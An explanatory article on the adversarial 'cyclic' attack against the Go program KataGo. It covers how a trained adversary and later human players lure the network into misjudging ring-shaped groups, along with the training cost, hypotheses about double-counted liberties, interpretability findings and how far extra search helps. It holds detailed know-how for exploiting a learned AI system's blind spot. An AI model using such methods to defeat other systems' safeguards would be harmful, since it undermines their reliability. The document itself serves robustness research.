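The estimate doesn't always fall in one step. In one game it swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on near-certain defeat. The adversary's own estimate changed much more slowly and was less extreme.

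KataGo loses these games because its network wrongly rates the ring as safe, not because it takes a risk. Its later moves follow from that rating. David Wu attributes the error to how the network counts liberties.

### When the attack fails

The adversary either captures a huge group or has given away most of the board for nothing, so both its wins and its losses are lopsided. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the co-authors work, shows ten games against the defended Latest with 4,096 visits on its website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

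Pelrine also studied ten of the adversary's losses. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, which the network probably treats the same way. In four, it could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let Black escape. This happened partly because A-MCTS-S ignores the victim's search, so it can wrongly predict that the victim won't defend and that the capture can wait. The adversary may also misjudge some rings itself, and it is not very good at Go.

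In the other six losses KataGo broke out, either by capturing part of the wall or by connecting the ring to another group. These moves are weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger. Pelrine thought that a program with a large lead would also play most of them to finish the game.

### How training arrived at the ring

The adversary did not use rings at the start of its training. To see how the strategy developed, Pelrine looked at games from about every tenth of the 545-million-step training run. Each time he picked five random games against each of four defended victims. Two were old KataGo checkpoints without search, one the very early checkpoint that opened the curriculum and the other from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The other two were Latest without search and Latest with 4,096 visits.

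In every win he examined, the adversary captured some group that KataGo had misjudged. It never won just because KataGo had played too cautiously.

He could find no consistent plan in the adversary's play early in its training. The adversary soon learned to beat the earliest KataGo checkpoint, usually with traps that worked within very few moves, but it improved only gradually against the later ones. The games suggest that KataGo's early networks, playing without search, miscount liberties in many kinds of position.

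By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating both later networks when they didn't search, and its games followed a pattern. It gave away most of the board so that KataGo would build one large group with few liberties. Around that group it left many kos, and many single stones in atari. KataGo often made the last mistake by filling one of its own two remaining liberties to keep two groups connected, after which the adversary captured everything. The group sometimes formed a ring, but more often didn't. The traps were very short, since KataGo could usually save the group, or the main part of it, right up to the capture. The adversary still won almost no games against Latest with 4,096 visits.

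Its win rate against the earliest checkpoint began to fall at the same time. Pelrine doubts that this weak network read the positions better than Latest did. It plays a lot of defensive moves when far ahead, even when other points are worth more. The stones in atari gave it plenty to capture, and some of those captures happened to rescue the big group. Human beginners avoid disasters in the same way, defending at random because they can't tell when they need to.

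From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It did very well against Latest without search, but it struggled against victims that searched until nearly 500 million steps. Pelrine attributes this to the length of the traps. Successful attacks on Latest with 4,096 visits seemed to need a moves-to-capture of at least three, and many attacks at this stage were still shorter, often because of leftover kos and stones in atari that no longer served a purpose. Near the end of training, the adversary began to produce rings with longer traps and to win consistently against stronger victims that searched.

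This final jump in the win rate against Latest with search may have been less sudden than it looks, because the adversary's average margin of defeat had already been shrinking gradually.

### The cost, and the size of board it needs

Training the cyclic-adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the estimated compute used to train Latest, but its 1.01 million games are less than 2% of the number Latest was trained on. On average, each game took about eight times as much compute as one of KataGo's own, because Latest searched heavily late in the curriculum. The researchers used a mix of newer Nvidia chips and converted the total to V100s by timing how fast each type generated games.

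An attacker could have stopped training much earlier. Against the defended Latest with 4,096 visits, a checkpoint that had used 750 GPU-days won 64.6% of its games, and one that had used 1,206 GPU-days, 7.6% of Latest's compute, won 94%. The finished adversary won 95.7%, so the last thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points against this opponent, though that training was against opponents that searched much more.

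Even the cheaper version cost about sixty times as much as the pass-adversary.

The attack also needs a large board. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, and Wang and colleagues tested it on each size against Latest with 8,192 visits. It built rings only on boards of 12×12 or larger, and won only on those sizes. Smaller boards probably can't fit a ring with an enemy group inside and a wall outside while leaving the attacker enough of the board to win. KataGo may still be vulnerable on smaller boards, since they made up only 11% of the adversary's training games, and an adversary trained only on them might find a different weakness.

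### How strong the adversary is

To get an outside measure of the cyclic-adversary's strength, the researchers put it on the KGS server and let anyone play it for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu. Amateur kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and dan ranks then count up from 1, so a 17 kyu player is a novice. The strongest KataGo bot on the same server was ranked 9 dan, 25 ranks higher.

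Tony Wang, the Go novice on the team, beat both adversaries by hand. He won by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic-adversary, and by more than 250 points with either colour against the pass-adversary. The cyclic-adversary is therefore the better player, as it must be to surround and capture stones in a ring attack.

### Programs the adversary had never met

Wang and colleagues next ran the cyclic-adversary against two other programs without further training. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000, enough for each to beat Latest with 128 visits in most games. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

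Those are small numbers, but a 17-kyu player should have won none of these games. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 explainer on the forum LessWrong, Tony Wang wrote that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have an Elo rating of about 3,245, which would rank in the top 250. He added that the adversary had won with the ring attack.

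The low rates probably reflect the attacker's limits more than the other programs' defences. Wang said that modelling Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo correctly would have taken a lot of extra software engineering, and he wasn't sure it would help. Wu set up test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, and found that all three badly misjudged rings, as KataGo did. He thought an adversary trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently. The researchers did not try that, but the human games support his guess.

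### Humans using the attack

Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's game records, then played it himself with no computer help during the games. On KGS he chose JBXKata005, a customised KataGo with no connection to the research team and the strongest bot available there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he captured the ring as usual in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

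He then gave the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones, placed on the board before the first move, and won at each one. Wang and colleagues note that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. That KataGo used a newer network, which Wu had trained for a tournament and which should be at least as strong as Latest. Pelrine won less reliably against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, winning six of nine games. According to FAR AI, in March 2024 he also beat a later KataGo network, which played without search and which its developers had already trained against the attack.

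Pelrine's games follow the same plan as the adversary's. The player puts a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, and then quietly surrounds the ring of stones the program has formed. The outer wall only has to keep the ring from reaching the rest of the board, so it doesn't need to be alive. Next the player starts filling the ring's liberties, even if a careful count shows that the race is lost, because the program usually plays elsewhere instead of fighting. The player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine failed to do this in his one loss to JBXKata005.

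KataGo's early moves in these games can be sensible. In Pelrine's game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring around it. KataGo's mistakes came after it had formed the ring, when it failed to defend. Pelrine had cut off the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it finally detected that it couldn't save the stones.

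The trap can also take many moves to complete. In one of the games against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer escape by move 189, although it still had several liberties, and Pelrine completed the capture around move 237. The encirclement doesn't have to be tight either. In the nine-stone game, it was full of holes at move 141, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured some of the key stones, but it did neither and Pelrine won.

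The Financial Times reported the match in February 2023 in Richard Waters's *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*, which describes Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine told the paper that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn and that an intermediate player could use it. The LessWrong explainer rates Pelrine as roughly the equivalent of an international master in chess, and its author thinks the method is reliable only for people whose basic Go is already good. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a thread on a Go forum, one member recalled that a 5-kyu player, which is an ordinary club level, had reported a successful attack two months earlier. This account is second-hand, but it gives some support to Pelrine's view.

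By the time Wang and colleagues published, humans outside the team had used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. One player on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten KataGo this way while giving it nine handicap stones. The evidence about Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, is weaker. A video shows it misjudging test positions with rings in the same way as KataGo, but this doesn't prove that anyone could steer a whole game into such a position.

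Go programs had known weaknesses before the ring attack. They misread ladders and went wrong in Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long, complicated corner sequence, but developers had already fixed both problems in the top programs with targeted countermeasures. Wang's team believes the ring attack was the first method to win consistently against top programs with substantial search without replaying a fixed sequence of moves. A person can adapt the plan to the position and needs neither access to the program's network nor a large supply of games against it. Someone could therefore find a weakness in a program that anyone can download and use it against one that outsiders cannot inspect. FineArt is close to an example, since the researchers were still trying to get access to it when they discussed its weakness.

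### Whether to call KataGo superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concluded from Pelrine's wins that no Go program should be called superhuman. Some readers objected that people hadn't worked out the strategy themselves. A training run had found it, using between 7% and 14% of the compute that went into KataGo.

The author answered with an example from chess. Suppose a player prepares for Magnus Carlsen by studying his games with a computer, which finds a refutation of one of his favourite openings. If the player uses it and wins, the player has beaten Carlsen. Winning means knowing something the opponent doesn't, and the result is the same wherever that knowledge came from.

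One critic extended the example, arguing that if someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times until a weakness turned up, it would be borderline whether that person had really beaten him. This is closer to what happened. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had practised with it, yet the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. People did find a small part of the attack unaided. Adam Gleave told Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, that the team began with a hand-made board position that KataGo completely misjudged. The training run added a way to reach such positions in a real game.

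Carlsen would fall for the refutation in the chess example once, then prepare an answer before the next game. JBXKata005 lost its ring in all 15 games because its weights were fixed and it could not learn between games. This makes its weakness worse than a gap in a human player's preparation, at least until the developers retrain it, which KataGo's developers had begun to do in December 2022.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, takes Pelrine's match as a sign that such systems may not extend what they know to unfamiliar situations. He had earlier wondered whether AlphaGo really understood Go or was relying on huge amounts of data. He quotes Stuart Russell, who told the Financial Times that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Russell is a co-author of the attack paper, which has the word "superhuman" in its title. FAR AI's *Even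 Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) argues that a system can surpass top professionals and still fail in ways they never would.

FAR AI's position fits the evidence best. Much of the argument is about what a rating can measure. By the usual Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate against Latest with 4,096 visits puts the 17-kyu cyclic-adversary about 620 points above it, and therefore far above every human. KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it beats every human who tries to win by playing good Go, but at least one human could reliably beat its networks of 2022 and early 2023.

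Marcus's doubt about understanding is harder to settle. A few months of practice can be enough for a person to see the danger that KataGo missed, which supports him. But Wu found that in many of these positions KataGo's mistakes disappeared when he broke the ring and left the rest of the tactical situation alone. That suggests a narrow gap with severe consequences, and it would be strange if the program had no grasp of liberties at all.

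The question of whether KataGo is superhuman came back in 2024, when later attacks led Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* to describe its superiority as fragile. Go players have mostly continued to call it superhuman. In an interview for Frank Lantz's *Go Lives* about the 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo took two stones from KataGo, the Go teacher Nate Morse called the program "100% superhuman". Shin faced a version more than three years newer than the ones Pelrine had beaten.

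## Why the network misjudges cyclic groups

KataGo's network rates a large ring-shaped group as safe almost regardless of how many liberties it has left. David Wu and Wang's team each edited a few stones at a time, reran the network, and found that the closed ring triggers the error. It is less certain why. Wu's detailed hypothesis fits most of the evidence, but experiments on the network's internals don't confirm it.

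### Breaking the ring without changing the game

These two invented boards differ only at B7. Black moves next.

```
    A B C D E F G H J         A B C D E F G H J
9   . . . . . . . X .     9   . . . . . . . X .
8   O O O O O O O X X     8   O O O O O O O X X
7   O X X X X X O X .     7   O O X X X X O X .
6   O X O O O X O X X     6   O X O O O X O X X
5   O X O . . X . X .     5   O X O . . X . X .
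4   O X O O O X O X X     4   O X O O O X O X X
3   O X X X X X O X .     3   O X X X X X O X .
2   O O O O O O O X X     2   O O O O O O O X X
1   . . . . . . . X .     1   . . . . . . . X .
```

On the left, sixteen black stones form a ring around seven white ones. On the right, White holds one corner of the ring, so Black's other fifteen stones form a long chain with two ends, at B6 and C7. The white stones inside still can't escape. On both boards, Black's group has two liberties, E5 and G5, and Black can save it by playing G5. A sound evaluation would be nearly the same for the two boards.

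Wang and colleagues built pairs like this on the full-size board and ran KataGo networks on them without search. They constructed one pair by hand, in which changing the colours of two adjacent stones closes or breaks the ring without changing the score, the status or liberties of any stone, or the best next moves. They made another pair by changing one stone in a position from a real game between one of the researchers and KataGo, which shifts the score by at most a point and doesn't affect who is winning. In both pairs the ring is dead and KataGo is losing, but many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the closed ring and the broken one very differently.

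The researchers added a pair of positions in which the ring is alive and KataGo is ahead. Moving one stone by one space opens or closes the ring. As a control, they used a position where a near-ring was already broken and changed only KataGo's latest move, which did not affect the ring.

Wu ran a similar test after a commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubted that the ring fully explained the error. The commenter pointed out that KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supported his view, since the network copes with inside liberties until a large ring is present. He posted three positions, each with one group surrounding another. KataGo misjudged only the one in which the surrounding group linked back to itself. The result was the same whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and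 the group inside it. Encirclement and inside liberties therefore can't explain the error on their own.

### Counting the same liberty twice

A convolutional layer updates each point of the board from the three-by-three block around it, so detailed information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. KataGo also pools a summary of the whole board at some layers, but this doesn't show which stones connect to which. Wu suggests that the network learned to use some channels to pass partial liberty counts along connected stones. For example, a stone with one liberty of its own that receives a count of 3 from the east would pass a count of 4 to the west.

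Here is one way to write that rule. Let $a(s)$ be the number of liberties that stone $s$ touches. The count that passes from $s$ to a neighbouring stone $t$ in the same group is

$$m_{s\to t}=a(s)+\sum_{r\neq t} m_{r\to s}$$

where the sum runs over the other stones of the group next to $s$. The estimate at any stone is its own $a(s)$ plus all the counts arriving there. Wu's version also has a penalty for empty points that touch the group on several sides, which this example doesn't need.

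The rule works on the right-hand board. F5 is the only stone that touches the chain's two liberties, so a count of 2 passes along the chain from F5 in each direction and stops at the ends. Every stone gets the correct total of 2.

The ring on the left-hand board has no ends, so the 2 that leaves F5 returns after 16 steps, gains another 2 and leaves again as 4. After 32 steps the total at F5 is 10, which is its own 2 plus 4 from each side. Over a full lap the equation would require $m = m + 2$, which has no solution, so the count grows until the network runs out of layers. A 40-block network that moved the count one stone per block would carry it two and a half times round this ring.

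Counting correctly on a ring requires a record of the points already counted. Wu points out that programmers often leave out this record when they write code that walks through connected points, and the code works until it meets a loop. Counting without the record needs less memory and is almost always right. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few of the network's layers can cover them and they appear in nearly every game.

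Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. They turn up in top professional play every few years and usually make the Go news. He was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason for the error, even if his details were wrong.

### Eyes, and the counts KataGo already has

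The same mistake could affect eyes. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, described a rule that starts anywhere on a group and walks in every direction, adding up eyes or liberties until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the walk never stops and counts the same eyes or liberties again. Overcounting eyes would be more damaging than overcounting liberties, because a group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties may still be dead if it has no eyes and its neighbours are safe. For this reason, Wu advised researchers to look for the error in eyes when he commented on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero's network.

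He also warned there against taking "liberties" too literally. Strong players care about how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group, including preparatory moves, and a network probably tracks something closer to that number.

The error probably isn't a plain miscount of liberties. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu's paper introducing KataGo, lists input features that mark every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. On the left-hand board, these features would mark all sixteen stones of the ring as having two. Yet KataGo often stays confident until one move before the capture, even though it has had the exact count for some time by then.

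But a group with only two liberties left is permanently safe if both are eyes, so the network still has to work out what kind of liberties they are. If it counts one eye twice, the exact liberty count won't correct the mistake. This makes the eye version of the hypothesis more plausible for the last stage of the attack, when the ring has few liberties left. The liberty version could still explain why KataGo ignores the danger earlier.

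Some rings are also safer than they look. A false eye is a point whose surrounding stones don't connect properly, so the owner may eventually have to fill it. If the group forms a ring, those stones connect through the rest of the ring, and the false eye can become real. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon. Wu notes that rings in ordinary games are often alive for reasons like this, so a rule that overestimates their safety rarely loses the game.

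### Is it the ring or the size?

Tseng and colleagues summarise Wu's idea more loosely, saying that the network judges whether a group is alive with a local rule that fails on larger groups. They cite Wu's own comment, so this isn't really a rival theory, but it leads to a different prediction. If size is the problem, a long group should confuse the network whether or not it closes into a ring. If double-counting is the problem, the network should judge a long chain with two ends correctly.

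The edited boards support the double-counting explanation, because breaking the ring removes the error while leaving the group about as large as before. But size also causes some errors by itself. Wang's team reports that Go programs occasionally miss that a very large group is one or two moves from capture, in positions an intermediate player would judge correctly. Before it consistently used rings, the cyclic-adversary also beat victims that played without search by capturing large groups, most of which had other shapes. Judgement of large groups seems to be fragile in general, and a closed ring makes it fail much more reliably.

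KataGo also seems to misjudge some rings with one stone missing, which is harder to explain because the gap ought to stop the count. The network may treat stones as connected when their owner could easily connect them, as human players do. In the invented pair above, a white stone fills the gap, so their owner cannot connect there.

Wu also reported that about two months after his team began using positions with rings to start a small share of self-play games, the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. This supports his claim that rings had been too rare to learn from, but a network using almost any wrong rule would have improved with this training. The link to convolution is weaker still, since Tseng and colleagues later found the same vulnerability in a transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

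### Inside the layers

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every channel at every point. They compared nine checkpoints spaced roughly evenly through training, with Latest in the middle. The last two had trained on ring positions, so the researchers could separate the effect of that training from the changes that ordinary training produces.

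The researchers ran all nine checkpoints on the real-game position with the closed, dead ring. Up to about layer 11, the checkpoints differed very little from Latest. After that the newest, cp580, gradually diverged from Latest, and the difference became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. The checkpoints that hadn't trained on rings stayed much closer to Latest. When the researchers averaged each channel over the board before comparing the checkpoints, both ring-trained checkpoints separated from the rest after layer 21.

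The clearest pattern was in layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels, mainly those labelled M4 and K15, differed between Latest and cp580 across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared a closed ring with a broken one using only Latest, in both the real-game and handmade pairs. With the living ring, the difference was fainter but still visible. In the control pair, where neither board had a closed ring, the two channels showed nothing unusual.

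So M4 and K15 respond to whether the ring is closed, but they may not cause the misjudgement. Closing the ring also changes the network's estimate of who is winning, and any channel that carries this estimate would change with it. A difference across the whole board is what one would expect from such a channel. The living ring fits this reading too, because KataGo is ahead there whether or not the ring is closed. The researchers suspect that the difference is fainter there because that ring doesn't depend on the illusion for its safety.

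The ring-trained networks also begin to differ several layers before layer 26, which suggests that the cause lies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say that the channels may not be the root of the problem. Even the earlier layers only show where the new training changed the network most, and training might have corrected the error somewhere other than where it began. The whole analysis rests on four pairs of positions.

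Researchers could test this directly with activation patching. They would run Latest on a closed ring, replace M4 and K15 with their values from the broken version, and check whether the value head's estimate returns to normal. If it did, the channels would be at least part of the path that produces the error. Repeating the test on earlier layers could then trace that path back towards its source.

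### Studies of similar networks

The Leela Zero study did this kind of work for ladders. It examined how the network detects a ladder breaker, a stone further along the ladder's path that would let the fleeing side escape, and found a single channel with an overwhelming effect on the judgement. The channel appears almost as early in the network as the slow spread of information through the layers allows. The researchers chose Leela Zero because its input shows little more than the recent positions of the stones, whereas KataGo's input already marks ladders, which would have made the question uninteresting.

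Haoxing Du, who worked on Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the 2023 LessWrong discussion that one team had looked at a problem related to liberty counting and hadn't got very far. She still thought it was "likely not that hard" to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works.

Later studies have applied similar methods to chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used activation patching on a network from Leela Chess Zero to test whether its representations of future moves affect the move it chooses now. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) trained a second network to break the activations of a Leela Chess Zero network into separate features, and related those features to Leela's search. These methods are useful for the ring problem, but neither study is about Go.

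The closest work on KataGo's own judgement is by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, who broke the value estimate into contributions from combinations of stones. Let $v$ be the logarithm of White's odds of winning. For two stones, their measure of the joint effect is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

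and the formula extends to larger sets by removing stones in every possible combination. They found that 80% to 85% of the combinations had a negligible effect, and that most of the important ones involved many stones.

This measure should detect a closed ring, because the ring exists only if all its stones are present. But the number of boards it requires doubles with each added stone. Zhou and colleagues analysed ten stones at a time, which takes 1,024 boards. The sixteen-stone ring above would take 65,536, and a ring of thirty stones would take more than a billion. The researchers were looking for shapes that could teach human players something, not for mistakes.

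In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Lin and colleagues tested whether a network that handles distant information better would also recognise rings better. They trained two ten-block networks on a million games by strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with transformer blocks among the convolutional ones. The mixed network's mean squared error in recognising rings was 1.07, against 2.58 for the convolutional one. Based on 24 of the cyclic-adversary's games, they estimated that its attack would work 23.91% of the time against the mixed network and 70.44% of the time against the convolutional one. The mixed network also recognised ladders better, at 80.01% against 59.15%.

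The two improvements together suggest that rings and ladders are both hard partly because they depend on stones that are far apart. The mixed network was still vulnerable. The convolutional network did badly even though it learned from human games instead of self-play, which fits Wu's point that rings are rare in both.

### Weaknesses that developers patched by hand

Go programs struggled with ladders long before the cyclic attack. Each side in a ladder has only one sensible move at a time, so a beginner can follow it across the board. A network has to judge a sequence that may last dozens of moves and depend on a single stone in the opposite corner. Wang and colleagues report that programs still misread ladders with thousands of playouts (roughly, visits) per move. KataGo avoids the problem because ordinary code works out each ladder and gives the result to the network as input. The code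 also supplies liberty counts, which reduces errors on very large groups.

Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger has too many branches for that approach, some with strange moves that a player has to know. Wu instead added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training data. Other programs still play some of these variations badly.

Mirror Go, in which one player copies every move on the opposite side of the board, has needed less attention. It wins occasionally, but games are long enough that a good move usually happens to break the symmetry eventually.

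Another failure has no obvious patch. Before the attack, Wang's team built a board on which Black can always win by connecting a row of separate groups. If White plays between two of them, Black joins those two, and otherwise Black joins any pair. A person can learn this strategy in a minute. When KataGo plays itself from that position, Black loses 40% of the time, probably because one wrong reply anywhere in a long sequence loses the game.

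Someone has to know about a flaw before writing a handmade fix for it. Code for ladders works because a ladder barely branches. A simple ring detector wouldn't settle whether a group is safe, because deciding whether the ring can escape, make eyes or win a race to capture its neighbours requires reading ahead. Wu found that ring positions come in many tactical kinds and that KataGo learned some more slowly than others.

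Wang and colleagues write that they didn't know about the ring weakness until they had trained the cyclic-adversary, but Wu had seen part of it earlier. He recalled on the forum that he had noticed ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero misjudging rings a couple of years before. The cyclic-adversary was the first program made to play for such positions. Until then, the error looked like one that ordinary opponents would almost never bring about.

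## How much search the attack survives

The pass-adversary stopped working once KataGo searched 32 visits per move, but the cyclic-adversary still wins most of its games when KataGo searches ten million. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic-adversary at 600 visits per move against Latest at several settings. The intervals below are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals calculated from their game counts. They contain every true win rate that the results don't rule out at the 5% level.

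| KataGo's visits per move | Pass-alive defence | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | off | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 50 | 82% | 68.6–91.4% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 50 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% |

The fall from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance. The fall from 82% to 72% is a difference of only five games and could easily be chance. An appendix to the paper gives 76.7% for the ten-million-visit games, without the number of games played, and this figure also lies well inside the interval for the 72% result. Even at the lower end of that interval, the adversary wins more often than it loses.

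By the usual Elo formula, the adversary's lead shrinks from about 620 points at 4,096 visits to about 160 at ten million, or roughly 135 points for each tenfold increase in KataGo's search. In ordinary play, the older KataGo network in the Elo chain gains about 490 points from a tenfold increase. The comparison is rough, because 50 games is a small sample and the benefit of extra search may level off at very high visit counts. Still, search seems to help KataGo far less against this opponent than against normal ones.

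The last two rows of the table probably make the adversary look slightly stronger than it is. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran KataGo's search on 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 threads at ten million, instead of the usual one. Each thread chooses its path down the search tree before the results from the other threads are available, so the search uses some visits less well. KataGo is therefore usually weaker with more threads at the same number of visits.

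The adversary's wins at ten million visits look like its wins at lower visit counts. The project website's *Cyclic attack* page shows eight games at ten million visits. The adversary won six, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Ten million visits per move is far more than anyone uses in practice. ELF OpenGo searched less than a hundredth as much in its games against professionals. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a search that size takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Measurements that Go players posted in *KataGo speeds of different hardwares*, a thread on the Online Go forum, roughly agree. Two RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards ran a 40-block network at about 3,000 visits per second, or 56 minutes per move. An iPhone 13 Pro ran at about 200 per second and would need 14 hours. A later card, the RTX 4070, reached 6,500 per second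 with a newer 18-block network and would need about 26 minutes. The shortest of the eight sample games lasted 306 moves, so at an hour per move KataGo's side alone would take more than six days.

### The adversary's own search

The adversary needs very little search. At ten million visits per move, KataGo searches more than 16,000 times as much as the adversary.

Wang and colleagues also varied the adversary's visits while keeping the defended Latest at 4,096, and played about 150 games at each setting. The adversary did best between 128 and 600 visits. Going above 600 did not help and may have hurt. The researchers take this as a sign that the strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that the adversary's search simulates a KataGo that plays without search, so extra visits only refine a plan against a different opponent from the one it faces.

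### Why a lower win rate may not mean better judgement

The attack's falling win rate suggests that search helps KataGo detect the threat to its ring, but Wang and colleagues name three other possible causes.

A-MCTS-S does not model KataGo's search, so the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. The adversary could win less often for that reason alone.

The second is that the adversary never trained against an opponent that searches this much. Its training stopped at 131,072 visits, and ten million is about 76 times that. With so much search, KataGo may play differently enough to disrupt the attack, even if it evaluates rings no more accurately.

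Third, a KataGo with more search might just form fewer rings. The researchers compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, but may be no better at recognising it.

The games against the million-visit victim help distinguish these explanations. The adversary lost nine of 50, and Pelrine found that in five of the nine it had trapped a ring and reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let KataGo break out. If the 41 wins also came from rings, as the adversary's wins normally do, KataGo let the adversary trap a ring in about 46 of the 50 games. The third explanation can then account for at most four of the adversary's losses.

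Pelrine and his colleagues tested the first explanation on the five games in which the adversary had a winning position but failed to win. They went back to the last point in each game where it could still force a win and had it choose its move again using A-MCTS-R, varying how many visits the simulated KataGo used.

| Simulated KataGo visits | Positions where the adversary found a winning move |
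|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. That is an upper estimate, because one correct move doesn't guarantee a win. Still, a large part of the drop in win rate at a million visits seems to come from the adversary's poor model of its opponent.

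The settings that take less compute are the most useful to an attacker. Simulating the victim's search with 100 visits at each of the adversary's 600 visits adds at most about 60,000 visits per move, 6% of what the million-visit victim uses. Simulating it with 100,000 visits would add up to 60 million, 60 times the victim's own search.

Simulating some of KataGo's search also helped the adversary in full games, though the results were noisier. The researchers gave a slightly earlier checkpoint of the adversary 128 visits and played it against a KataGo with 8,192. Its win rate generally rose as they increased the number of simulated visits, but not at every step, and each setting had only 48 games. An older checkpoint, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, gained more. With A-MCTS-R it won every game in the comparison, while its win rate with ordinary sampling fell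 as KataGo searched more. The finished adversary gained nothing from A-MCTS-R against victims with up to 128 visits, because it was already winning nearly every game. Full simulation took too much compute to test at higher visit counts.

### The same positions with more search

Fixing the position and changing only the number of visits is a cleaner test of whether search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary plays no part, and the ring is already on the board.

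Pelrine took ten games that the defended Latest, playing at 1,600 visits, had lost to an older version of the adversary. In each game he found KataGo's last chance to win with correct play. He preferred positions where the right and wrong moves were clear, because many positions also allow moves that only postpone the outcome, such as a threat the opponent has to answer. He then ran KataGo's search on each position at increasing visit counts and noted whether its top-ranked move won, lost or settled nothing.

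He did the same for six positions from a different sample of games at 1,600 visits. These were the shortest traps in that sample, with the adversary capturing the ring only three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake.

| Visits | Ten lost games: winning move | Ten lost games: inconclusive | Ten lost games: losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
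| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Search helps here. At 500,000 visits, which would take the two RTX 2080 Ti cards under three minutes, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten games.

A beginner could read out the six three-move traps, but KataGo solved none of them at 5,000 visits, well above the level at which it becomes superhuman. It still missed one at a million visits, and found the right move only when Pelrine raised the search to 2.5 million. Simple look-ahead would be enough to solve a three-move trap, but KataGo's search relies on the same network that rates the ring as safe.

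More search doesn't always bring steady progress either. In one of the ten games, KataGo chose the winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and the winning one again at 250,000. Its evaluation can also swing from one turn to the next. In the ko fight described earlier, KataGo's estimate fell from 91% to below 1% in two moves and was back above 99% four moves later, according to the project website's *Game analysis* page.

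These results come from a small set of positions that Pelrine chose because KataGo had gone wrong in them at 1,600 visits, so changing the search could only improve the score. The steady rise in correct moves is still hard to explain by luck. A more serious limit is that the ten games came from the older adversary, which had never trained against KataGo at more than 256 visits. An adversary trained against much heavier search might create positions that are harder for KataGo.

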